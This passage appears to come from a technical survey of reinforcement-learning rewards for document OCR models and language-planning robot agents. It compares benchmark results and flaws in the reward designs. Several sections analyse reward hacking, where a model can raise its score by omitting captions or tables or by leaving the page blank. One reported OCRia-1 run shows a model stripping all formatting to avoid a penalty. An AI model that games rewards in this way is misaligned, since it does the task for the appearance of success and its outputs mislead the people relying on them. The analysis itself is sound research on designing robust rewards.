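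Its effect on the pages was much larger. Across three benchmarks, the share of correct evidence pages that the model identified rose from 52.7 to 91.5 per cent. On one of them, MP-DocVQA, the original model scored 87.4 on answers but identified only 46.1 per cent of the evidence pages. Afterwards, the figures were 87.5 and 91.7 per cent. This helps anyone who has to check an answer, though the usual benchmark score does not measure it. The page figures count only the correct pages found, so they would not show whether the model marks too many. The training labels for pages came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the team kept its annotations when its answers matched the known ones, so a right answer based on the wrong page could pass the filter.

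*DocThinker* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea within a page. The model draws a box around the region that supports its answer and earns a point if the overlap between that box and the labelled region is at least half of the total area they cover. Other rewards cover the format, the answer and a clearer rewording of the question. Removing the box reward lowered the score on infographics from 0.689 to 0.637 and on scanned documents from 0.795 to 0.775, so learning to point at the evidence also helped the model answer. The rewording reward is easier to exploit because part of it just measures the share of new words.

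Both systems add their rewards, so a model can earn some reward without getting both the answer and the evidence right. In DocR1, a correct answer with the wrong page earns 2 points out of 3, the same as a wrong answer with the right page. DocR1's page reward also fails when the document does not contain the answer. The correct set $G$ is then empty, and every set of marks scores 0, including the correct one, which marks every page irrelevant.

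## Unit tests as the reward for page transcription: olmOCR 2

The rewards for stained invoices and evidence pages compare the model's output with one correct answer, but a full page can have several correct transcriptions. In *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR*, Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) of the Allen Institute for AI therefore rewarded their model for passing small checks rather than for matching a reference text. They borrowed the idea from software, where a unit test checks one small piece of a program's behaviour.

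olmOCR 2 is a 7-billion-parameter VLM that turns PDF pages into plain text in natural reading order. The institute has run olmOCR on more than 100 million PDFs to produce training text for its language model Olmo 3 (Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini, 2026, *The olmOCR Project*), so transcription errors can end up in that training text.

### A caption with two right places

The 2025 paper uses a page with two passages of main text, coloured green and yellow, and a floating caption to illustrate the problem. The green passage should run straight into the yellow one, so the caption may come before or after both but not between them.

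Edit distance does not capture this difference. Suppose the green passage has 600 characters, the yellow passage 200 and the caption 200, and the reference happens to put the caption first. Moving either 200-character block past the green passage takes about 400 edits, half deletions and half insertions. The table uses the same similarity formula as the invoice example.

| Output | Acceptable? | Similarity to reference | Test: green, then yellow, with no caption between |
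|---|---|---|---|
| Caption, green, yellow | Yes | 1.00 | Pass |
| Green, yellow, caption | Yes | about 0.60 | Pass |
| Green, caption, yellow | No | about 0.60 | Fail |
| Caption, yellow, green | No | about 0.60 | Fail |
| Green, yellow (no caption) | No | 0.80 | Pass |

A harmless placement scores the same as two broken reading orders. The last row, where the caption is missing, is a bigger problem for training. Omitting the caption always scores 0.80, while including it in an acceptable place scores 1.00 or 0.60, depending on the reference writer's arbitrary choice. If the model guesses that choice less than half the time, it scores higher on average by omitting the caption. The order test also passes in that row, so a second test has to check that the caption is present.

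Comparing characters is also an unreliable way to check formulas. In LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, `\frac{a}{b}` and `{a \over b}` produce the same fraction despite looking quite different as text, while the incorrect `\frac{a}{6}` differs from the first by only one character. The unit test therefore renders the formula with KaTeX, a program for displaying mathematics on web pages, and compares the relative positions of its symbols with those in the correct version.

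This does not always work. In *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) examined 440 formula tests that their model had failed on scientific papers. In 143 of them, the model's formula looked the same as the reference when rendered, but its LaTeX was not in the form the test expected.

### Six kinds of test

The team first wrote such tests to evaluate models. Their benchmark, olmOCR-Bench, has 7,010 tests on 1,403 pages, and people checked the tests by hand. Each test passes or fails, and there are six kinds:

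- **Text present:** a given phrase appears exactly in the output.
- **Text absent:** a given header, footer or page number does not appear.
- **Reading order:** one sentence comes before another.
- **Table cells:** a cell with a given value has the right neighbour, for example "1,250" directly under "2024".
- **Formula:** the formula looks right when drawn.
- **Baseline:** the output contains no long repeated phrases and no characters from the wrong language.

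### Rebuilding real pages as HTML

Handwritten tests took hours of work, far too slow for reinforcement learning. For training, the team had a general VLM, Claude Sonnet 4, build pages whose correct content a program could look up:

1. The team samples a page from a real document that is hard to transcribe, such as a paper full of mathematics.
2. Claude describes the layout, including the columns, tables, images, headers and footers.
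3. Claude rebuilds the page in HTML, the markup language of web pages, at the original dimensions.
4. A program draws the HTML as an image, and Claude compares that image with the original page and corrects the HTML.
5. A program extracts tests from the final HTML. Text inside header and footer tags becomes text-absent tests, formulas become formula tests, and randomly chosen table cells become position tests.

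The model is trained on images of the rebuilt pages, not the originals, so a misreading by Claude does no harm. If Claude reads 1,250 as 1,350, the rebuilt page shows 1,350 and the test checks for 1,350. Starting from real pages also gives more varied layouts than filling in a few fixed templates would.

Labelling mistakes could still produce incorrect tests. If Claude put an article's title inside the header tag, the resulting test would penalise a model for transcribing the title. Pages rendered from HTML are also cleaner than many real ones, since they have no stains, creases or faded ink.

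The final set has 2,186 pages and 30,381 tests, or about 14 per page. It cost roughly $0.12 a page, or around $260 in total.

### From passed tests to a reward

Poznanski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 267,962 real pages. They then trained it with GRPO for one pass over the rebuilt pages, sampling 28 transcriptions of each page. The reward for a transcription is the share of the page's tests that it passes. A transcription that passes four of six tests earns 0.67, and GRPO compares that score with those of the other 27 transcriptions of the page.

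Two smaller rewards cover format. The first gives one point if the output ends with an end-of-text marker, which discourages endless repetition. The second gives up to one point for listing information such as the page's language and rotation at the top of the output.

The team repeated this training with six random seeds and averaged the weights of the resulting models. Three runs used an update that works token by token, and the other three used one that treats the whole output as a unit.

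### How much came from the reward

The overall score on olmOCR-Bench rose from 78.5 for the previous version to 82.4 for olmOCR 2, each with a margin of error of 1.1 points. The middle column below shows a model fine-tuned on the new data without reinforcement learning.

| Category (per cent of tests passed) | Previous version | New fine-tuning data only | olmOCR 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas in scientific papers | 78.6 | 70.8 | 83.0 |
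| Formulas in old scans | 79.9 | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| Tables | 72.9 | 77.9 | 84.9 |
| Old scans | 43.9 | 45.6 | 47.7 |
| Headers and footers | 95.1 | 93.7 | 96.1 |
| Multiple columns | 77.3 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| Long passages of tiny text | 81.2 | 78.7 | 81.9 |
| Baseline | 98.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Overall | 78.5 | 78.3 | 82.4 |

The score for tables rose 12 points, the most of any category, but five of those points came with the new fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning also accounts for four of the 6.4 points gained on multiple columns. The score for formulas in scientific papers fell almost eight points with the new data and then rose twelve.

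The four-point gain from the middle column to the last combines the effects of synthetic pages, reinforcement learning and averaging six models. The paper reports no run with averaging alone and none with ordinary fine-tuning on the synthetic pages, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the reward.

Most of olmOCR's progress since its first release came from ordinary engineering rather than unit-test rewards. The first release scored 68.2 in February 2025, and engineering changes added ten points before the team introduced those rewards. The team gained 4.6 points by sampling with little randomness and increasing it only when the model failed to stop. They gained another three by fixing a bug that put the image and the instructions in a different order in training than in use.

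### LightOnOCR before and after reinforcement learning

*LightOnOCR* (Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It applies the same kind of unit tests to LightOnOCR-2, a model from the company LightOn with only 1 billion parameters, and reports scores just before and just after reinforcement learning.

They also changed the reward. They added a penalty for repetition, which they detected by compressing the output, since repetitive text shrinks far more than normal prose. They checked that every formula could be rendered and rejected untidy ones, such as those with unbalanced brackets. They dropped the reward for information at the top of the page.

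LightOn's largest change was to reverse the text-absent tests. It wants the transcription to include everything visible on the page, even page numbers, so its reward gives credit for headers and footers. Taghadouini and colleagues also point out that an empty output gets a perfect score on the original header and footer tests. If the reward is the share of tests passed, a blank transcription of a page with two text-absent tests out of six would earn 0.33.

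Reinforcement learning raised LightOnOCR-2's score from 81.8 to 83.2, excluding the header and footer category. Scores rose by about five points on formulas in both scientific papers and old scans, and by 2.3 points on tables. The share of outputs stuck in repetition fell from 1.14 to 0.50 per cent.

The score on old scans fell from 47.0 to 42.2 per cent. When the team applied only 40 per cent of the weight change from reinforcement learning, the score on old scans recovered to 45.4 and the overall score was 82.4. This suggests that reinforcement learning caused the drop. Training on clean synthetic pages is a plausible reason, though olmOCR 2 trained on similar pages and improved slightly on old scans.

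How headers are treated has a large effect on any ranking. With the original header tests included, LightOnOCR-2 passes only 19.7 per cent of them, and its overall score drops to 75.2.

### Objections to pass-or-fail tests

*DocPO* (2026), which trains on graded scores instead, describes the olmOCR 2 reward as sparse. Rangapur and colleagues object that a test gives no partial credit, so a nearly correct table can score the same as a missing one. This is true of a single test but less so of a page. When tests check several randomly chosen cells from the same table, a model that gets most of the table right passes most of the tests, and a page with 14 tests has 15 possible scores.

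Coverage is a more serious weakness. Fourteen tests leave most of a dense page unchecked, and a wrong digit in a table cell doesn't lower the reward if no test covers that cell. LightOnOCR's results on OmniDocBench, a benchmark that relies heavily on edit distance, are consistent with this concern. On English pages, LightOnOCR-2's text error rose from 0.059 to 0.082 after reinforcement learning, although its tables and reading order improved. For the previous LightOnOCR model, text error almost tripled, from 0.090 to 0.267, while its olmOCR-Bench score rose. Taghadouini and colleagues give OmniDocBench less weight because edit distance is sensitive to formatting conventions. The scores alone don't show how much of the increase in error came from formatting changes and how much from misreadings in text that no test covered.

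A pass rate also counts every failure equally. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, argue that writing 1,250 as 1,350 should lower the score a lot, while writing it as 1250 should not lower it at all. Their benchmark computes one score for how much content the model recovered and a cap that falls with each serious error, then takes the lower of the two. A single critical error must lower the score by at least ten points out of 100, however long the page is. In their trials, the formatting score met this requirement in 96 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for the rule-based score in their previous benchmark. The team chose the severity levels by judgment, and users can change them.

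Scoring a whole page with a single number, whether from tests or edit distance, creates another problem. *P2TPO* (Zu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two transcriptions of the same page, one with a correct formula but no table, the other with the table but a garbled formula. Both may earn about the same reward, and GRPO then treats all their tokens alike. P2TPO instead compares each table, formula or paragraph with its counterparts in the other samples and credits the tokens that produced it. On OmniDocBench, this raised a 2-billion-parameter model's score from 92.17 to 93.12, while ordinary GRPO reached 92.25. The difference is small, but P2TPO also beat GRPO on the other 12 test sets.

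### Training on the same kind of test as the benchmark

Poznanski and colleagues trained olmOCR 2 on different pages from those in olmOCR-Bench, but scored its transcriptions by the benchmark's own rules. A gain on the benchmark could therefore come partly from learning its conventions.

Results on other benchmarks are mixed. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, which uses graded scores, and compares olmOCR 2 with the previous version. On clean pages, text errors fell from 0.332 to 0.257 and reading-order errors from 0.379 to 0.276, while the table score rose from 83.2 to 90.7. These improvements show that the gains are not limited to olmOCR-Bench. But the formula score fell from 40.2 to 11.2, which left the overall average roughly unchanged at 54.5.

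*WeVisDoc* (2026) reports a much smaller fall in formula scores for the same two models on the same benchmark, from 58.7 to 56.9 on clean pages. A discrepancy this large suggests a difference in the scoring procedure more than in the models. One possible cause is that olmOCR 2's new fine-tuning data marks formulas with brackets, which a program that looks for dollar signs could miss. Still, neither set of results shows the improvement in formulas that olmOCR-Bench does.

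*TexOCR* (2026) applies unit-test rewards to a task with stricter requirements, converting page images into LaTeX source. It adds tests for whether each citation has a bibliography entry and each figure reference points to an existing figure.

### Where olmOCR-Bench stands now

The highest published score on olmOCR-Bench is 87.6, from Infinity-Parser2-Pro, a much larger model with 35 billion parameters. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training with graded rewards, using edit-distance similarity for full pages and a tree-based score for separate tables. A model can therefore do very well on the benchmark without being trained on unit tests. Infinity-Parser2 also had 5 million training samples and a newer base model, so its score does not show that edit distance is the better reward. LightOnOCR-3, released in October 2026 with 4 billion parameters, has a published score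 of 86.3.

Part of the newest models' lead over olmOCR 2 comes from the size of the page images they receive. Rangapur and colleagues raised OCRia-1's score by 2.4 points just by giving it larger images. They also reran several rivals with every page at the benchmark's standard size, and all scored 1.8 to 5.7 points below their published figures. Infinity-Parser2-Pro fell to 83.2 and LightOnOCR-3 to 82.1. OCRia-1 came first with 83.5, though its own developers ran the comparison. olmOCR 2's published score at that image size is 82.3, so when image sizes are equal, the newest models are only about a point ahead of a model from October 2025.

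Old scans are still the hardest category. Published scores on them range from 41.8 to 58.2 per cent, while most systems pass more than 80 per cent of the tests in every other category.

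## Graded rewards for text, tables and formulas: DocPO

The tests used to train olmOCR 2 either pass or fail. A graded reward instead gives each part of a page a score between 0 and 1, so a table with one wrong cell scores higher than a table with ten. DocPO, a method from Tencent, grades text blocks, tables and formulas each with a different score.

DocPO starts from Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a smaller version of the VLM behind olmOCR 2. Training began with fine-tuning on 490,000 full pages, followed by GRPO on 612,000 cropped images, each showing a single element, with eight outputs sampled per image.

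### A score for each kind of element

DocPO scores text with the similarity formula from the invoice example. Benchmarks usually report one minus this score, called normalised edit distance, which is the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text. A value of 0.02 means about two edits per hundred characters.

For tables, the score has to reflect structure as well as characters. A table in HTML forms a tree, in which the table contains rows and the rows contain cells. Tree edit distance is the lowest total cost of turning one tree into another by adding, removing and changing nodes. DocPO charges 2 for a structural error, such as a missing cell or a heading that spans the wrong number of columns, and 1 for wrong content. The reward is

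$$R_{\text{table}}=1-\frac{\text{weighted tree edit distance}}{\text{size of the larger tree}}$$

A table with 20 rows and 10 columns has 221 nodes, counting the table, its rows and its cells. One wrong figure lowers the score to 0.995, and one wrong span lowers it to 0.991. Swapping two column headings counts as two content errors and also gives 0.991, although all 38 figures in those columns are now mislabeled.

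For formulas, DocPO combines three checks:

$$R_{\text{formula}}=v\,(0.8\,m+0.2\,s)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the LaTeX compiles and 0 if it does not, $m$ is 1 if a judge model finds the output equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is the edit similarity. Applied to the fraction from the olmOCR 2 examples, the formula gives these rewards:

| Output | Correct? | Edit similarity | DocPO reward |
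|---|---|---|---|
| `\frac{a}{b}` (the reference) | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `{a \over b}` | Yes | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| `\frac{a}{6}` | No | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| `\frac{a}{b` | No, does not compile | 0.91 | 0 |

Edit similarity alone ranks both wrong outputs far above the correct alternative. DocPO ranks it above both, though it still deducts 0.16 for the alternative's notation.

The judge is a 7-billion-parameter language model that compares the two LaTeX strings without seeing the image. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 195 of 200 test pairs. Because it relies on the reference, it cannot detect errors in the reference. With reward weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the trained model scored 93.93 on formulas, compared with 93.01 for the judge's verdict alone and 92.86 for edit similarity alone. Equal weights gave 92.76, lower than either signal alone.

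### What each reward added

The developers tested DocPO on cropped elements from OmniDocBench, the most widely used benchmark for document parsing. OmniDocBench measures text by normalised edit distance and tables by tree edit distance similarity (TEDS). For formulas it uses character detection matching (CDM), which renders the predicted and reference formulas as images and compares their characters. The overall score is the average of the three measures, after converting text error to a percentage score. The average excludes reading order, which has a separate score.

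They also built a harder test set of 8,100 text blocks, 998 tables and 480 formulas, including many that earlier models had failed on.

| Element and measure | Training reward | OmniDocBench | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text error (lower is better) | No reinforcement learning | 0.0358 | 0.0910 |
| | Edit distance | 0.0238 | 0.0330 |
| | Edit distance, sharpened | 0.0125 | 0.0220 |
| Formula score | No reinforcement learning | 92.61 | 86.69 |
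| | Edit distance | 92.86 | 85.89 |
| | DocPO formula reward without the syntax check | 92.93 | 86.61 |
| | DocPO formula reward | 93.93 | 87.69 |
| | DocPO formula reward, sharpened | 94.70 | 92.88 |
| Table score | No reinforcement learning | 89.30 | 83.20 |
| | Edit distance | 90.05 | 86.01 |
| | Tree edit distance | 91.70 | 87.21 |
| | Tree edit distance, sharpened | 93.01 | 90.60 |

On hard formulas, the edit-distance reward made the model slightly worse than it was without reinforcement learning. The DocPO formula reward raised the score by one point, but that gain disappeared without the syntax check. Sharpening, which changes the scale of the reward, added another 5.2 points.

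Text shows the opposite pattern. Plain edit distance produced 84 per cent of the total error reduction on the hard set, and sharpening produced the rest. Tables fall in between, with sharpening producing a little under half of the gain.

The comparison with the model trained without reinforcement learning probably overstates the effect of the rewards, because that model trained only on full pages, while the others also trained on hundreds of thousands of cropped elements. The comparisons between rewards do not have this problem.

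A similar difference affects DocPO's comparison with other systems. It averaged 95.49 on OmniDocBench's cropped elements, while olmOCR 2 scored 93.05 and Infinity-Parser, another model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 89.13. The test suits DocPO better than olmOCR 2, which was trained to read full pages, although *DocPO* presents it as matched because every model received the same crops. PaddleOCR-VL, which has under a billion parameters and normally works on cropped regions, scored 94.87.

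### Does sharpening do what DocPO says?

As a model improves, its outputs for a table might score 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93. DocPO's developers argue that scores this close together give GRPO little to learn from. Before computing advantages, they therefore raise each score $M$ to a power that grows during training:

$$r=M^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=1+8\left(1-e^{-s/\tau}\right)$$

At training step $s=0$, the power is 1 and the scores are unchanged. The power reaches about 6 at $s=\tau$, which by default is roughly halfway through training, and then approaches 9. When recent rewards vary widely, a controller shortens $\tau$ so the power grows faster.

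Raised to the 9th power, the scores 0.99 and 0.97 become 0.91 and 0.76, so the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.15. But DocPO uses the standard GRPO advantage, which divides by the group's standard deviation. This removes most of the increase, as the first row of this table shows.

| Scores of four outputs | Advantages at power 1 | Advantages at power 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.41, 0.37, −0.52, −1.27 |
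| 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.30 | 0.65, 0.58, 0.51, −1.73 | 0.97, 0.53, 0.16, −1.66 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.72, −0.37, −0.66, −0.69 |

The advantages in the first row were not small before sharpening, and even scores of 0.999, 0.997, 0.995 and 0.993 would give the same advantages without it. Close scores therefore do not by themselves weaken the signal in this version of GRPO, so DocPO's main explanation fails for groups like this one. The explanation would fit a version that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The developers concede in an appendix that sharpening does not guarantee larger normalised advantages.

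Sharpening has a much larger effect when the scores are uneven or low. In the second row, GRPO encourages the three good outputs almost equally because the fourth one failed. Power 9 separates them, increasing the best output's lead over the second best from 0.07 to 0.44. In the third row, all four outputs are poor. Power 9 encourages only the best and discourages the second best, which would be encouraged without sharpening. That may help on difficult formulas, where only one sample out of eight comes close to being right. It may also explain why raising the power gradually works better than using a high power from the start, when many outputs are still poor.

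DocPO's experiments do not test this explanation, but one result fits it. The developers tried replacing each score with its rank in the group, which would give every row of the table the advantages 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. In a test on 80,000 samples, ranking reached 88.32, compared with 92.18 for sharpening. Ranking evidently discards useful information about the distances between scores.

The benefit of the schedule itself is less certain. On tables, fixed powers of 2, 4 and 8 gave 92.1, 91.9 and 92.3, while the growing power gave 93.01. DocPO reports one result per setting. When Zu and colleagues repeated their own training runs with five random seeds, table scores on full OmniDocBench pages had standard deviations of about 0.5 to 0.8 points. The growing power's 0.7-point lead over the best fixed power could therefore be chance. The 5.2-point gain on hard formulas is harder to attribute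 to chance.

Sharpening also cannot correct how the original score ranks outputs, because raising scores to a power preserves their order. If edit distance scores a harmless change of notation lower than a misread digit, the sharpened reward does too.

### Missing, misplaced and invented elements

DocPO trains on one element at a time, so its reward cannot register a missing paragraph or two columns in the wrong order. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Parser*, scored whole pages instead. Their reward first matches the paragraphs in the output with those in the reference, then adds three terms:

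$$R=R_{\text{edit}}+\left(1-\frac{|N-\hat N|}{N}\right)+\left(1-\frac{D}{N(N-1)/2}\right)$$

$R_{\text{edit}}$ is the average edit similarity of the matched paragraphs. $N$ and $\hat N$ are the numbers of paragraphs in the reference and the output, and $D$ is the number of paragraph pairs in the wrong order.

The two layout terms, paragraph count and order, improved the results. On English pages in OmniDocBench, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 43,000 documents gave an overall edit distance of 0.198. Reinforcement learning on the same documents gave 0.169 with the edit term alone, 0.159 with the count term added and 0.141 with all three. On Chinese pages, most of the improvement came from the count term, which lowered the edit distance from 0.224 to 0.200. Adding the order term lowered it to 0.197.

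Yet the formula can reward a model for omitting text. Suppose a model reads a page of ten paragraphs perfectly but puts the opening caption at the end. Nine of the 45 pairs are then in the wrong order, so the reward is 1 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8. If the model drops the caption instead, the other nine paragraphs still match perfectly and in order, and only the count score falls, so the reward is 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9. Unless the software separately penalizes unmatched paragraphs, a model that is unsure where the caption belongs earns a higher reward by omitting it. Wang and colleagues do not report that their model learned to do this.

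Tencent's HunyuanOCR models show a similar move from one score to several. *HunyuanOCR Technical Report* (2025) describes a single edit-distance reward for the entire output, including tables and formulas. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *HunyuanOCR-1.5*, separate the output into plain text, tables and charts and score each part differently:

$$R=\lambda_1R_{\text{text}}+\lambda_2\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}R(e_j)$$

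where $e_1,\dots,e_M$ are the tables and charts in the reference and the two $\lambda$ weights balance the parts. Half of a table's score comes from its content and half from its structure. Li and colleagues replaced ordinary TEDS in both halves. They found its structural score too opaque to show the model which part of a table was wrong, and its content score unfair to formulas that look the same but use different LaTeX. The chart score ignores the order of rows and columns, since a chart's data means the same either way.

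The sum includes only elements that exist in the reference. If the model invents a second table on a page that has one, the software removes the extra table from the plain text and, as the formula is written, never scores it. The reward in Alibaba's *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) has a related gap, because it omits the table score when the reference contains no table.

HunyuanOCR-1.5 gives no reward to an output that exceeds the length limit for its task or that ends in a short phrase repeated many times. If a model repeated a line in the middle of the page and then recovered, only the text score would penalise the repetition.

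On OmniDocBench 1.6, HunyuanOCR 1.5 scored 93.67 on tables and 94.50 on formulas, up from 91.01 and 87.68 for the first HunyuanOCR. The new model also had new training data and accepted larger images, so it is unclear how much the new rewards contributed to these gains.

### Comparing the rendered result

Tables and formulas transcribed as HTML or LaTeX can be rendered as images, so a reward can compare the rendering with the original. *MonkeyOCR v1.5 Technical Report* (2025) does this for tables with a learned reward model. This model is a VLM that receives the original image, the transcription and an image rendered from the transcription, and predicts whether the transcription is correct. Its training data includes correct tables paired with wrong attempts by the fine-tuned model, so that it learns to recognise typical mistakes.

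Once trained, the reward model needs no reference transcription, so GRPO can use large numbers of unlabelled tables, which DocPO cannot. However, the reward model may miss errors, such as a 3 that should be an 8 in small print or a kind of error that was absent from its training pairs, and the policy can then receive full reward for the mistake. LLaVA-RLHF had the same problem when its reward model failed to detect details that the policy had fabricated.

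OvisOCR2 makes the more predictable choice of CDM as its reward for formulas, and scores text by edit similarity and tables by TEDS. These are the same three measures used in the overall OmniDocBench score. olmOCR 2 similarly trained on the kinds of test in its own benchmark. OvisOCR2 has only 0.8 billion parameters but scored 96.58 on full pages, the highest in its developers' comparison.

OvisOCR2 came first on PureDocBench's clean pages with a score of 81.55. On pages that people had photographed, photocopied or otherwise recaptured, it scored 66.56, behind Google's general model Gemini 3.1 Pro at 71.98. OvisOCR2's reinforcement learning had mostly used synthetic pages, for which exact references are easy to obtain.

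The developers also found that training the small model directly with this reward was unstable. The model moved further from its starting point, and its table quality fell late in training. They instead used the reward to train a 4-billion-parameter model, then taught the small model to match the larger one's token probabilities.

### From a page's score to the wrong characters

Zu and colleagues' P2TPO compares outputs element by element, so it can also penalise omissions by scoring a missing element as 0. If three of four samples transcribe a table with a score of 0.9 and the fourth omits it, the first three each get an advantage of 0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73.

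The omitted table has no tokens to receive that penalty, so P2TPO applies it to the tokens on either side of the gap, where the model should have started the table. When every sample makes the same mistake, ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal, but P2TPO assigns a negative advantage that grows with the distance from a perfect score.

Within a mostly correct element, P2TPO then concentrates blame on the tokens that differ from the reference. If an element has $L$ tokens, of which $N$ are wrong, and its advantage is negative, the weight on each token is

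$$d=1-\eta+\eta\,\frac{L}{N}\;\text{ if wrong},\qquad d=1-\eta\;\text{ if correct}$$

If four of 200 tokens are wrong and $\eta=0.1$, each wrong token has a weight of 5.9 and each correct one 0.9. The weights still add up to 200, so the total penalty is unchanged. When the advantage is positive, the extra weight goes to the correct tokens.

Placing the extra weight on the right tokens appears to matter. When Zu and colleagues moved it to random tokens in the same element, average scores fell on 12 of 13 test sets. Compared with a simpler version that scored only matched elements, the full method lowered the share of elements missing from the output from 1.09 to 0.95 per cent, and the share of characters missing inside matched text from 6.72 to 5.53 per cent.

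This precision makes P2TPO more dependent on its references. If a reference contains a typo, or uses one of several valid notations for a formula, the method can concentrate the penalty on correct characters. Zu and colleagues acknowledge that annotation noise, repeated text and alternative notation can disrupt the matching.

### Testing a reward before training on it

The caption example shows that a sensible-looking formula can favour a bad output. For OCRia-1, Rangapur and colleagues looked for such flaws in advance by running every reward term on answers they had constructed for the purpose. Their reward has 34 terms, 12 of them penalties, and the tests led to three rules:

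- **A term with nothing to compare must return 0.** Some terms had returned a middling score in that case, which gave an empty answer a quarter of the total.
- **A check on order must also require content.** An empty page has nothing out of order. Infinity-Parser's order term, as written, gives it full marks.
- **A check on counts or labels must require correct placement.** Otherwise, an answer can score well with every element in the wrong place.

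The third rule addresses errors like the swapped column headings. One of OCRia-1's chart terms gives credit for a value only if it appears under the right row and column headings.

Penalties can also encourage a model to omit content. Subtracting points for short outputs could give an output covering half a page a lower reward than an empty one, so DocPO reduces the credit for content instead. For the same reason, the penalty for unfinished tables covers both tables that break off and tables with far too few rows. If it covered only tables that break off, leaving a table out would be penalized less than failing to finish it.

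These precautions did not prevent problems when the reward terms were combined. GRPO uses differences in reward within a group, so a term that varies a lot can dominate even if its weight is small. In one run, the formatting term became the largest influence within ten steps, the table term's influence halved, and table scores fell.

The team then tried a published remedy that rescales every term to vary by the same amount, which led to a clear case of reward hacking. One penalty applied when the model used more bold, italic or other styling than the page contained. This penalty was usually zero, but rescaling gave it as much influence as the scores it was meant to protect. The model avoided it by removing all formatting, and both the formatting score and the overall score dropped.

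OCRia-1's final training used reward weights set by hand. A safeguard cuts the weight of a group of reward terms by up to 70 per cent when the sampled outputs no longer differ on that group. The team also designed a rescaling method that leaves out the penalties, but has tested it only on stored outputs.

Even a well-tested reward depends on the accuracy of its reference. For half of the 11,234 pages in OCRia-1's reinforcement learning, a model wrote the reference from the page image alone. If that model misread a figure, OCRia-1 was rewarded for making the same mistake. olmOCR 2 avoided this problem by training on images of its rebuilt pages.

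Rangapur and colleagues credit OCRia-1's results mainly to careful selection of training data. They don't report comparing the 34-term reward with a simpler one, so the value of the extra terms remains unmeasured.

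## Feedback for embodied agents that plan in language

An embodied agent acts through a real or simulated body. Unlike a model reading a page, it changes its surroundings as it works, so an early choice can rule out a later one. In many of these agents, a VLM looks at the scene, reasons in text and chooses the next step, such as "open the cabinet", and a separate controller moves the robot. Researchers mostly test such planners in simulated homes, where a program can check the outcome.

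Feedback on plans is difficult for two reasons. A plan can read well and still be impossible to carry out, and the failure of a long task does not show which step caused it. Researchers call the second difficulty the credit assignment problem.

### A mug and a closed cabinet

Suppose a robot with one gripper has to put away a mug, and its planner chooses these steps:

1. Go to the counter.
2. Pick up the mug.
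3. Go to the cabinet.
4. Open the cabinet.
5. Put the mug inside.

Each step sounds sensible, but the cabinet is closed and the robot cannot open it while holding the mug. The attempt breaks down at step 4 because of step 2. The robot should have opened the cabinet first. Different kinds of feedback affect the two steps differently:

| Feedback | Step 2: pick up the mug | Step 4: open the cabinet |
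|---|---|---|
| Final success only (GRPO, one of eight attempts succeeds) | −0.38, like every other step | −0.38 |
| Preference pair at step 4: "put the mug down" beats "open the cabinet" | No change | Less likely with a full gripper |
| Preference pair at step 2: "go to the cabinet" beats "pick up the mug" | Less likely while the cabinet is closed | No change |
| One point per subgoal, in any order: mug in gripper, cabinet open, mug inside | +1 | 0 |
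| One point per subgoal, in a fixed order: cabinet open, mug in gripper, mug inside | 0 | 0 |

When the reward depends only on final success, GRPO penalises the harmless walk to the counter as much as the real mistake. Telling the two apart takes many attempts, and if all eight attempts in a group fail, the planner learns nothing. The preference pair at step 4 is easy to collect because the simulator reports the failed action, but it only helps the planner recover. The pair at step 2 would prevent the mistake, but it is harder to collect because picking up the mug succeeded and the failure came later. Trying several continuations from the same point can reveal this pair, and *MCTS-EP* (2025) uses tree search to gather preference data for planners in this way.

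A subgoal reward can reinforce the mistake. If having the mug in the gripper counts as progress, step 2 earns a point even though the cabinet is still closed. Making "cabinet open" the first subgoal removes that point, but whoever writes the subgoals must already know the right order.

The training algorithm matters too. PPO's value model can learn to predict that holding a mug in front of a closed cabinet rarely leads to success, which lowers the advantage of step 2. *StructRL* (2026) notes that PPO also links each reward to the group of actions that earned it, while GRPO adds up all the rewards in an attempt before comparing attempts. Under GRPO, rewards for intermediate stages still raised two robot models' success on long simulated kitchen tasks by 3.4 and 1.3 percentage points over an earlier method. Success stayed low on 16 task combinations absent from the reinforcement learning.

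### Preference pairs from failed steps

In *EMMOE*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) built pairs like the one at step 4. They steered a simulated robot by hand through 100 household tasks and divided the recordings into 966 steps, each with camera images and written reasoning. In one task, the robot must check the fridge for bananas and add one if there are none. An agent that fetches a banana without checking the fridge first fails the task, even if the fridge ends up with a banana in it.

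The 930 successful steps and GPT-4o's rewordings of them gave 3,720 examples for fine-tuning the planner in a system called HomieBot. The planner was Video-LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter VLM. The team also built 10,104 preference pairs and used the 8,984 from its 90 training tasks for DPO. Some of these pair a failed step with the replacement that worked, but the team had excluded only 36 recorded steps from the fine-tuning set as failures, so it made most of the pairs by altering successful steps. It swapped a step with the next one, replaced an action with one outside the allowed list, or changed the choice of controller.

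Preference pairs made by swapping steps in a demonstration can teach an agent the order that the mug task requires. If the demonstration opens the cabinet and then goes to the counter, the pair labels "open the cabinet" as the better next step. But this method also treats harmless changes of order, such as fetching a fork before a spoon, as mistakes.

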